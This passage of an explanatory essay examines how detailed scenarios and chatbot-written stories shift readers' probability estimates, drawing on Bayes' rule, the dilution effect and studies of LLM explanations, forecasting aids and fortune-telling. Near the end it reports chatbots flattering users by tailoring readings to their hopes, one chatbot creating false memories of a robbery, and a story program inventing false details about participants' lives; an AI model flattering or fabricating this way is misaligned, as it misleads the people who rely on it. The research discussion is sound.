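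The essay probably contributed to the fall in DoorDash's shares, because DoorDash was its main example and no other news that day explains the drop as well. It probably had little to do with IBM's fall, which was the largest. For the market as a whole, nobody can separate the essay's effect from those of the tariffs and the earlier worries about AI. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the fall may have been "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman was similarly cautious in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. Ground News' *Software, Payment Shares Sink After Citrini Post on AI Risks* reported that markets recovered the next day.

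Even if the essay caused the whole fall, share prices wouldn't show how likely investors thought the crisis was. If they expected it to reduce share prices by 30%, a 1% fall could mean they now thought it about three percentage points more likely. The fall could also have come from traders who thought the story was nonsense but sold that morning because they expected others to take it seriously. Oninvest reports that James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, thought the essay had triggered selling by investors who were already worried.

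The essay contained no news, as Krugman pointed out, but its argument was new to some readers and could have given them a reason to change their minds. Other economists thought the argument was wrong. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a reply from Citadel, a large trading firm, which pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. The firm also argued that if companies rushed to replace workers with AI, computing would become more expensive and the replacement would slow down.

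Van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of 10–15% when the essay had been circulating for almost a week, according to summaries of a podcast interview, Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). He must have meant a crisis of roughly this kind, because the exact sequence of events in a 7,000-word story would be far less likely. Before the interview, Lichtenberg (2026) had warned in *People are getting fake news on their phones* that the story "risked mutating into fact" as people shared it, despite Citrini's disclaimer. He had no survey of readers to support this.

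### Did readers' estimates rise?

In June 2026 a scenario called "Europe 2031" spread among European politicians. Its eight authors describe a Europe shut out of the AI race and unable to defend itself against AI-powered hackers. The *Guardian* reported that members of the European Parliament had read the scenario and that it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany, according to Mike Pearl's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (2026).

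Pearl wrote a book of hypothetical disasters. He told readers not to base decisions on it, but some said it had scared them and asked him for advice. He thinks people treat such stories as predictions whatever the author says. His readers' fear doesn't prove this, because people can fear an event without thinking it more likely.

Pearl also says that writers of such stories choose an ending and work backwards. This would be a good reason to distrust the stories, since they would include only the steps that lead to the ending. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they wrote the darker version of *AI 2027* forwards, one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending. They added the other version to show a more hopeful ending.

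No one appears to have published a survey of readers' probabilities before and after reading any of these three scenarios. The nearest measurement comes from a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who estimated, both before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies continued largely unimpeded.

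The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. People who had heard little about the subject raised theirs by 12 percentage points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median could only move by a whole range.

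This doesn't show whether a vivid story inflates estimates. Soares presented arguments rather than a scenario, so newcomers may have had good reasons to change their minds. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

### Dismissing a story because it is vivid

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and give a scenario too little credence. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which probably sounded like science fiction to many people. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked the scenario's claims and found that the technical ones had mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, followed by AI agents that work in groups. He also expected companies to earn enough by 2023 to justify training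 runs costing more than $100 million.

His political and cultural predictions were much less accurate. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, which turned out smaller than he had feared, and an internet divided into separate ideological worlds, which didn't happen. He did correctly predict sweeping controls on AI chip exports. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, although Marcus had doubted that AI agents could become so useful for research so quickly. But *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and Chinese companies still compete with one another.

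In 2021, the whole of "What 2026 Looks Like" had almost no chance of coming true, but a reader who ignored its claims about AI agents for that reason would have missed the most useful part. Readers can avoid this mistake by judging each claim separately. They should still be careful about drawing lessons from one successful scenario, because people remember the stories that came true better than those that didn't.

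Forecasts without a story can also underestimate AI progress. Kestin and Soares note that AI became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. This one example doesn't show how common such errors are, or that reading a detailed story would have improved the forecast.

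## When is it reasonable for a detailed story to raise an estimate?

Suppose the claims handler thought she had a 5% chance of losing her job by March before she asked the chatbot anything, and she raised that estimate after reading its story. The increase could be reasonable if the story gave her a new fact or described a way of losing her job that she had overlooked. It could also be reasonable if the story's detail was a sign that its author had relevant knowledge.

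If a story shows a claims handler a way she could lose her job that she hadn't considered, it should raise her estimate only if the estimate left that possibility out. If she reached 5% by thinking of a takeover and an office move, she should add something for being replaced by software. If she gives that 4%, and it can't happen together with the others, her new estimate is 9%. But if she took the 5% from a base rate, such as the share of claims handlers who lose their jobs in a year, it already includes losses from causes she hadn't thought of. She should then go higher only if the cause is too new to have affected past cases.

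### Bayes' rule

New facts and signs of knowledge are evidence, and Bayes' rule determines how much they should change an estimate. The rule is simplest with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, because the event happens in one case for every 19 in which it doesn't.

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a colleague in the personnel department tells the claims handler that the company will announce redundancies on 14 January. She thinks there is a 60% chance he would name a date if she were about to lose her job, and a 20% chance if she weren't. The ratio is 3, so her odds rise from 1 to 19 (5%) to 3 to 19 (about 14%). If he makes up dates whenever anyone asks, the ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 5%.

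Raising an estimate after hearing a detail is consistent with the conjunction rule. Redundancies on 14 January are still less likely than redundancies on any date, but hearing the date can reasonably raise the estimate for both, because people who know about a plan can usually give details and most other people can't.

### Witnesses who agree

Coherence can also be evidence when different people supply the parts of a story. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder inquiry with three witnesses. One says the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another says the weapon was a kitchen knife, and the third says the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. Bovens and Hartmann argue that the fit between these statements should raise a detective's confidence only if the witnesses are independent, so that each reports only what they observed,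 and partially reliable, meaning better than guessing but not perfect. If the witnesses agreed on a story beforehand, its coherence is very weak evidence.

They give a formula for the probability that all the statements are true once the witnesses have made them. For three witnesses it is

P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here a₀ is the probability, before anyone testifies, that all three statements are true, a₁ is the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. The ratio x is the chance that a witness makes a statement if it is false, divided by the chance that they make it if it is true. Suppose x is 0.5, so each witness is twice as likely to make a statement if it is true as if it is false.

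| How the statements fit together | All true | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stand or fall together | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 30% |
| They are loosely related | 5% | 30% | 45% | 20% | 15% |

Both sets of statements start with a probability of 5%, but the more coherent set ends up twice as probable as the other. If the witnesses had answered by tossing coins, x would be 1 and both sets would stay at 5%.

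The chatbot's story does not meet the independence condition, because one program wrote all eight steps and fitted each to the ones before it, much like witnesses who agree on a story beforehand. Three chatbots telling the same story would also be weaker evidence than three independent witnesses, because developers train chatbots on much of the same text.

### Trusting a source because it sounds right

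People often don't know how reliable a source is and have to judge it partly by what it says. In *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, Jarvstad and Hahn (2009) explain how Bovens and Hartmann used this idea to defend some answers to problems like the one about Linda.

Suppose one stranger says that Linda is a bank teller, and another says that she is a bank teller and a feminist. Each stranger is equally likely to know the truth or to answer at random. From a description of Linda, a listener already thinks there is a 10% chance that she is a bank teller and a 90% chance that she is a feminist, and treats the two as independent. By Bayes' rule, the listener should believe the first stranger's claim with 25% probability and the second's with 33%. The second stranger seems more likely to know Linda because the added detail is one the listener already thought likely. The conjunction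 rule still holds, because after hearing the second stranger, the listener should put the chance that Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist, at slightly more than 33%.

This probably doesn't explain most people's answers. If it did, adding another likely statement should make the fallacy more common, and adding an unlikely one should make it rarer. Jarvstad and Hahn tested this with 60 students, who read about a dull but intelligent man called Bill. The fallacy rate was 60% for the usual pair of statements, 60% with an extra likely statement and 45% with an extra unlikely one, and the differences could be due to chance. The test was weak, because the students didn't find the "likely" addition especially likely. But in three experiments reported in *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2011), Jarvstad and Hahn again found little support for the model, although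 people did infer a source's reliability from how likely its statements were. Cevolani, Crupi and Festa, in *The whole truth about Linda*, mention the further objection that the standard problems don't refer to separate sources. In questions about the future, people would have to imagine two forecasters whom nobody had mentioned.

The calculation can still show when a source deserves more trust, but it assumes that an uninformed source answers at random. A stranger who knows Linda has a 90% chance of saying "feminist", and one who answers at random has a 50% chance, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of the stranger knowing her. A language model with no information about the claims handler's employer won't write at random. Because its training favours plausible text, it might include a plausible detail 90% of the time anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the detail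 gives the claims handler no reason to trust the rest of the story.

### The opposite story

The same reasoning applies to the whole story, because the chatbot writes whichever ending the claims handler asks for. If it would have written an equally coherent story in which she keeps her job, the story's coherence has a likelihood ratio near 1. Suppose a chatbot can write a convincing story for 95% of the outcomes that later happen and 90% of those that don't. A convincing story then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which raises an estimate of 5% to 5.3%.

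She can check this by starting a new conversation and asking for an equally long and detailed story in which she still has her job in March. If both stories are convincing, she should ignore how coherent they are. If the second depends on a string of lucky accidents, the contrast may be some evidence that her job is at risk. The same check works for arguments that a model writes for and against the same answer.

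This argument comes from probability theory, not an experiment. It also relies on her to judge fairly whether the stories are equally convincing, which may be hard if she has been picturing one of them all week.

A detailed story may contain useful facts even if its coherence isn't evidence. For example, it might mention that a user's employer has advertised for someone to install claims software. If she confirms this, it should change her estimate as much as if she had read it in a newspaper, or in a single sentence without the story. If the chatbot invented the advertisement, it shouldn't change her estimate at all.

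The outcome the chatbot writes about can also be evidence if she didn't specify it. Suppose she asks only what next year will be like for someone in her position, and the chatbot writes about redundancy. If it does this for 40% of the people who go on to lose their jobs and 20% of the others, the ratio is 2 and her 5% becomes about 10%. The chatbot's answer would then reflect something the model had learned about who is at risk. But the model may write about redundancy because people write more about losing jobs than about keeping them. It would then do so about equally often for both groups, and her estimate should stay at 5%. A single answer is also weak evidence of which outcome the model tends to write about, since it generates text partly at random.

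### Irrelevant details

Many details in a story are true but nondiagnostic, meaning they are equally likely whichever hypothesis is correct. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so they should not change the estimate. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley showed that such details can weaken people's response to diagnostic evidence, a pattern called the dilution effect.

In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They told the students to answer 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if they found the information useless. Students who knew only Robert's study hours gave predictions about 0.58 points from 3.0. The gap was 0.32 for students who also read that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. These details lowered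 predictions for the Robert who studied 31 hours and raised them for the one who studied 3.

The irrelevant details had a larger effect on students who expected to explain their judgments in an interview later. For these students, the gap shrank from 0.62 to 0.11. Their notes suggest that they tried too hard to find meaning in the details. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and inferred from this that his grades would be poor.

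Psychologists disagree about why dilution happens. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, attribute it partly to the rules of conversation, since people usually assume that what others tell them is relevant. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, think that irrelevant details cause dilution when they make someone seem less typical of a category, such as lazy students. More typical details can remove the effect or even reverse it. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes an experiment with simple perceptual stimuli in which people judged mixed evidence accurately but overestimated the strength of relevant evidence on its own, so the irrelevant information improved their judgments.

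### A theft with two suspects

It is hard to be sure that a detail about a student's life is irrelevant to his grades. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by fixing the probability of every clue and telling participants what it was. They randomly assigned 379 people at the University of Siena to one of three versions of the same problem.

In the "Story" version, participants read about thefts in a small town with two suspects, then received ten clues. Each clue had a 45% chance of incriminating the real thief, a 30% chance of incriminating the other suspect and a 25% chance of naming neither. A clue against one suspect therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a clue that named neither had a ratio of 1. The neutral clues included a reward from the mayor and a stolen collection of old coins. "Story No Info" was the same but replaced each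 neutral clue with a message saying there was no new information. In "Urn", participants worked out which of two urns someone was drawing coloured balls from, and white balls were the neutral clues. After each round, participants estimated the probabilities and earned more money for accurate answers.

| | Story | Story No Info | Urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 112 | 139 |
| Neutral rounds after which people changed their estimate | 76.3% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
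| Average change after a neutral round, in percentage points | 14.2 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| People whose answers best fitted a rule of weighing real clues but returning to 50% after neutral ones | 36.7% | 8.9% | 21.6% |

People often changed their estimates even when they had received no information, so the detail can't explain every revision. But the changes were nearly three times as large after an irrelevant clue in the story as after a message that there was no news. Many participants reset their estimates to exactly 50%, even when earlier clues strongly favoured one suspect. These resets were 15 to 28 percentage points more common in Story than in Story No Info, except when the earlier clues were most lopsided. There were too few of those cases to tell. More people fitted the reset rule in Story than with the urn, but when Albertazzi and colleagues compared rounds with equally strong earlier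 evidence, the difference in resets could have been due to chance.

A reset to 50% raises a low estimate and lowers a high one. Someone who goes from 5% to 50% has treated an irrelevant clue as if it had a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of the claim, while a move from 90% to 50% implies a ratio of 9 against it. Irrelevant detail therefore doesn't always inflate estimates, though a pull towards 50% would inflate them for wars, crashes and other events that people initially think unlikely.

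The resets also seem to affect later estimates. If someone who is 80% sure a suspect is guilty receives a neutral clue and then another clue against that suspect, their estimate should rise to 86%. If they reset to 50% in between, it rises only to 60%. In Story, the answers after a reset were on average close to what people would give if they had started from 50%. Albertazzi and colleagues then simulated longer investigations. With resets as common as in Story No Info, it took a median of 42 clues to become 95% sure of either suspect, and with resets as common as in Story, it took 74. Someone could therefore delay a decision by adding true but irrelevant details, and a fact-checker would find no errors.

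People who answered 50% may not have thought the suspects equally likely. The payment was 100 × (1 − error²) points, so an answer of 50% guaranteed 75 points, while an answer of 90% earned 99 points if right and 19 if wrong. A person who felt less sure how to read the evidence might have chosen the safe answer. Albertazzi and colleagues consider this explanation but didn't measure how uncertain people felt. The message in Story No Info may also have helped people keep their estimates, because it told them plainly that they had learned nothing.

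With two suspects, 50% is an obvious neutral answer. Tetlock and Boettger's students moved towards an average grade instead, because the researchers had given them one. A reader who knows the base rate for market crashes might return to it and so correct an inflated estimate, but a reader with no base rate in mind might drift towards 50%.

### A test for any scenario

A reader can separate the evidence in a scenario from the story around it in five steps.

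1. Before reading, write down a probability for the outcome by a particular date.
2. After reading, list the facts you can check and any routes to the outcome that you hadn't considered. Leave out details that would be equally likely either way.
3. In a new conversation, ask the same model for an equally detailed story in which the outcome doesn't happen, and make the same list.
4. Check the facts. Estimate a likelihood ratio for each one that is true, and multiply the odds by it. Allow for an overlooked route only if your first estimate left it out.
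5. If both lists are empty, keep the probability you wrote down.

The claims handler starts at 5%. She confirms one fact from the first story, that her employer has signed a contract for the software, and gives it a ratio of 3. She also confirms one from the opposite story, that a fifth of her team will retire this spring, and gives it a ratio of one half because the retirements make it easier for the company to cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If the two facts are independent, her odds are now 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. She leaves out the merger in November and the list in March because neither has happened yet.

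## What do text and stories written by language models do to readers' judgments?

Few people who ask a chatbot about the future will write down a probability first and multiply odds afterwards. To test how its stories affect them, researchers could give some people a scenario written by a language model and others a one-line description of the same outcome, then ask everyone for the outcome's probability as a percentage. Researchers have so far run only parts of this experiment, either asking for percentages about answers to quiz questions or using stories but asking about feelings and policies instead of probabilities.

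### Arguments about everyday events

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's arguments could change how plausible ordinary events seem. The team took 100 questions from two collections for testing common sense in AI, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, the team kept one wrong answer and the answer that the collection counts as correct, in this case a bedroom. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a short argument that each answer was plausible and another that it was implausible. It argued that the bedroom was plausible because a bedroom is private, and implausible because people in many households share one.

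Online participants saw an argument for an answer, an argument against it, or both, and rated the answer "impossible", "technically possible", "plausible", "likely" or "very likely". The team compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 from an earlier study, in which the same answers were rated without any argument.

| Answers | Average rating without an argument | Change with an argument for | Change with an argument against | Change with both |
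|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct | 4.11 | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social situations, wrong | 2.34 | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| General knowledge, correct | 4.35 | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| General knowledge, wrong | 2.41 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating by almost half a point, although the arguments contained no new evidence about the situation. They described circumstances that would make the answer more likely. For example, a dropped glass may well bounce if it lands on a trampoline. Nobody had mentioned a trampoline, so readers seem to have rated the answer too highly. Some of the increase may be reasonable, because a reader who couldn't think of any way for the answer to be true has now learned of one.

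The same kind of argument lowered the ratings of correct answers. Palta and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that people expect speakers to say no more than they need to. If a model argues that something obvious is plausible, readers may conclude that it is only plausible. The rating scale may also have contributed. Its midpoint was "plausible", which the researchers had also asked the model to argue for, and the supporting arguments moved ratings of both kinds of answer towards that midpoint.

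If people react to scenarios in the same way, a detailed story would raise their probability estimates for events that seem far-fetched, but could lower them for events that seem nearly certain. For example, employees who are almost sure their company will survive the year might become less confident after reading a ten-paragraph account of how it will.

Arguments against an answer had a stronger effect than arguments for it. Ratings of correct answers fell by more than a point, from "likely" to roughly "plausible". Ratings of wrong answers fell about as much after an argument against them as they rose after an argument for them, even though they started closer to the bottom of the scale. When people saw both arguments, ratings of wrong answers hardly changed, but ratings of correct answers still fell by about 0.7 points. This suggests that the claims handler could undo most of the inflation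 by also asking for the story in which she keeps her job, but reading both sides might also make her less sure of things she had good reason to believe.

Nobody can convert half a point on this scale into percentage points, because people may differ in how far apart they place "technically possible" and "plausible". The arguments GPT-4o wrote were a few sentences long and had no characters or sequence of events.

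### Stories about the reader's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied longer and much more personal texts. Their program asks a person about their life and writes the opening of a story in which a policy risk affects them. The person continues the story, and whenever they pause, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

The first of two preregistered experiments had 1,007 participants. One group spent about six minutes writing a story that began with them learning that the next appointment with a medical specialist was 14 months away, because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. Another group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and a third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment had 894 participants and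 the same design, but the story was about a cyberattack on satellites.

| Topic | Comparison group | Effect on closeness | Effect on policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security | Read an expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.90 | 0.67 |

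The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote with the program felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the expert's story. For an effect of 0.90, the figure is about 82%.

Neither experiment measured how likely people thought the event was, so the results don't show whether judged probability rose. Psychologists count an event's likelihood as one part of how distant it feels, but the questions were about other parts, such as whether people could clearly imagine effects on themselves and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. Someone who has just spent six minutes imagining those effects will naturally find them easier to imagine. Older experiments link ease of imagining to judged probability, so a rise would be unsurprising.

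The change in attitudes doesn't show that people's sense of probability was distorted either. A person could put the chance of a satellite attack at 1% both before and after writing, yet realise how much damage it would do and reasonably want to spend more on preventing it. Many participants did learn something like this. About a third of the substantive comments on what had worked in the satellite experiment mentioned a dependence on satellites that people hadn't noticed, often for card and phone payments.

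Writing with the program had less effect on people who already knew the subject. Among those who knew little about science funding, it increased closeness by 0.55 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. Among those who knew more, the increase was 0.16, and their attitudes hardly changed.

Specific details helped some participants and put others off. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in comments about what had worked and in comments about what hadn't. Some people said it made the consequences concrete. Others thought no cancer patient would wait that long, or doubted that funding cuts had caused the wait. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Two others reported that the program had added false details about their own lives,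 such as a call to an aunt who had died.

These complaints are a good sign, since readers should be more sceptical of a 14-month wait than of a long wait, which is more probable. But doubts about the story didn't stop it from having an effect. Readers complained of implausibility more often in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed more.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. Participants accepted only 17% of its suggestions, and those who accepted more of its text felt no closer to the issue. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the program as a whole, so most of the effect may have come from the personal opening or from the act of writing, which someone who reads a finished story from a chatbot does not do.

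### Longer answers and persuasive explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated, as a percentage, the probability that each was correct. In one set of experiments, some answers came with only a statement of confidence, about nine words in all. Others came with a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, or a long one of 64 to 115 words.

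People gave higher probabilities to answers with longer explanations. The data were 25 times more probable if long explanations raised estimates above short ones than if they made no difference, and the evidence that short explanations raised estimates above bare answers was stronger still. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, readers gave the right one the higher probability about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time on the same questions. Statements such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' estimates, so people were still paying some attention to the words.

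The explanations raised readers' estimates without helping them judge which answers were right, which is almost exactly what inflation of judged probability means. But the probability that an answer is correct is different from the probability that something will happen next year. The models tested were also GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all far weaker than current ones. Extra trust in a newer model would be justified more often, but that is no reason to think readers have stopped being influenced by the length of an explanation.

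Length may matter less once every reader has some explanation. Palta and colleagues found almost no link between an argument's word count and how far it moved people's ratings. In an experiment with 1,364 people, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants became more confident in their own judgment after seeing a model's answer, especially when the model also stated how confident it was.

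How convincing a story is might matter more than how long it is. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a short profile and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also read a prose explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

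People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Somewhat persuasive explanations seemed to have a similar effect, though the evidence was weaker, and the effect tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. None of the explanations made people more accurate, apparently because people followed both right and wrong predictions more often. Participants learned after every judgment whether they had been right, so they had a better chance to notice bad advice than someone who reads a story about 2030.

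In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They expected the problems to be too hard for the participants to check. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
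|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and written reasoning persuade people without informing them. But in their data, an argument that the answer was right raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 4, so it must have contained some useful information. Presenting arguments both for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. This fits Palta and colleagues' finding that a counterargument cancels most of the effect of a supporting one. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, though, so chance could easily explain a seven-point gap between groups.

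Explanations can also clearly help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from a model that was right on six questions out of ten. Those who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5%, which was better than the model alone. People given explanations by human experts got just 55.5%. Readers of the model's explanations followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its mistakes, though they still missed over half of the mistakes.

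The result was different for visual puzzles, in which 27 people had to find the missing piece of a pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw a model's answer, then stayed about the same, at 49%, when they saw an explanation in words or as a heat map. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help depends on the task. One likely reason is that a reader can check a written argument against a written question line by line. Readers can't check most of a scenario this way because its events haven't happened, so explanations may be less useful for scenarios than for a logic test.

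In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models, rather than people, judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. The explanations didn't improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made the models worse at noticing unreliable forecasts. People may not react the same way. When Palta and colleagues gave their rating task to 17 language models, supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of correct answers, whereas they had lowered people's ratings.

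### A forecasting assistant with bad habits

A deliberately biased chatbot improved people's forecasts in the experiment that seems hardest to reconcile with the worry about inflated probabilities. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to answer six questions about future events. Participants could consult a chatbot and could earn more money for accurate forecasts. One group's chatbot had instructions to follow the methods of the best human forecasters, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for errors in its own reasoning. Another group's chatbot had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

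Both advanced chatbots made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Without one question that produced some extreme results, the improvement was 41% with the careful chatbot and 29% with the biased one. The researchers hadn't planned that second comparison and call for more work on how robust the pattern is.

A biased adviser can help people whose own estimates are worse. If a chatbot had told the median investor in Shiller's surveys that the chance of a crash was 4%, its estimate would have been more than twice the historical rate, but much closer to that rate than the investor's own 10%. A scenario could also help people with very inaccurate estimates if it led them to think about causes they had ignored.

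The experiment doesn't show that the bias was harmless, because the control group's chatbot was a weaker model and also gave no numbers. Comparing the two advanced chatbots, one careful and one biased, is fairer, and the careful one may have been better. The chatbots also gave forecasting advice, often with a figure that people could adopt or adjust, whereas a scenario usually comes without one. Schoenegger and colleagues measured how accurate people's estimates were, not whether they went up, so the results would be the same whether the biased chatbot raised or lowered estimates, provided the errors were equally large.

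### Faith in predictions about oneself

People may respond differently when a model describes their own future. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with 1,305 people based on Newcomb's paradox. In the main version, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing, and participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They heard that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the system had predicted they would take Box B alone. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

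In the first experiment, 41% of people gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% gave it up with an AI and 15% with a random process. No AI had predicted anything. Participants had no information about the system's accuracy, but on average they thought it was right about 62% of the time.

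Some philosophers think it can be rational to leave Box A behind, because your own choice is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. But even on that view, the predictor has to be good enough. If it is right with probability p, taking only Box B pays an average of 3p dollars, and taking both pays

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

Taking only Box B and taking both boxes pay the same on average when p, the AI's accuracy, is two-thirds. At the average estimate of 62%, taking only Box B would pay $1.86 on average and taking both would pay $2.14. That estimate therefore didn't justify giving up the dollar on either view, though some individuals may have believed the AI was much more accurate. Confidence in the AI can't be the whole explanation, because people who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates of its accuracy.

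The effect also partly persisted with experience. One group played five rounds against a system that always predicted they would take both boxes. In the last round, 31% took only Box B, about twice the share who did so with a random process in the earlier experiment. But the effect may not be specific to AI. When Naito and Shirado put similar choices into everyday settings, such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's.

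Naito and Shirado think that AI predictions narrow the futures people consider, but they measured people's choices, not which futures they considered. Participants made their first choice without seeing a prediction. The experiments suggest that some people treat an AI as an authority on their own behaviour before it has shown them anything. Readers might give a chatbot's story about their lives the same authority, though nobody in these experiments read one.

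### Fortune-telling with chatbots

Some people ask chatbots for this kind of story. In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,045 social media posts by people who had used chatbots as fortune-tellers. The most common subjects were romance and careers. Users typically gave their date and time of birth and asked the model to interpret them using a traditional Chinese method. About 28% of the posts expressed trust in the results, 36% scepticism and 6% distrust. Sceptics often suspected the chatbot was telling them what they wanted to hear.

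The team also interviewed 20 users, who each asked a chatbot, usually DeepSeek, about a subject that mattered to them at the time. Before and after the reading, 17 of them rated their confidence in an outcome, such as having a paper accepted, from 0 to 100. The other three rated how likely they were to make a decision, such as changing jobs.

Of the 17 ratings of an outcome, 11 rose, one fell and five stayed the same. The average rose from 63.5 to 70.7. The largest change was in a self-employed 39-year-old woman's confidence about her future earnings, which rose from 60 to 90. Two of the unchanged ratings started at 100, so they couldn't have risen.

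A birth date is no evidence about whether a journal will accept a paper, so if these ratings were estimates of probability, a rise based on the reading alone was inflation. But the interviews had no control group, and explaining their thoughts aloud to a researcher could by itself have changed people's ratings. Some of the topics, such as "general fortune", were too vague to have a probability. Confidence can also affect an outcome that depends on a person's own effort.

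The readings were also flattering, which may matter more than how vivid they were. Seventeen of the 20 participants noticed that the chatbot adapted its answers to their tone and hopes, and it often ended on a positive note even when it began with difficulties. The chatbot that created false memories of a robbery also tended to agree with people. An equally detailed prediction of failure might have lowered people's ratings, and only comparing the two kinds of reading would separate the effect of detail from the effect of good news.

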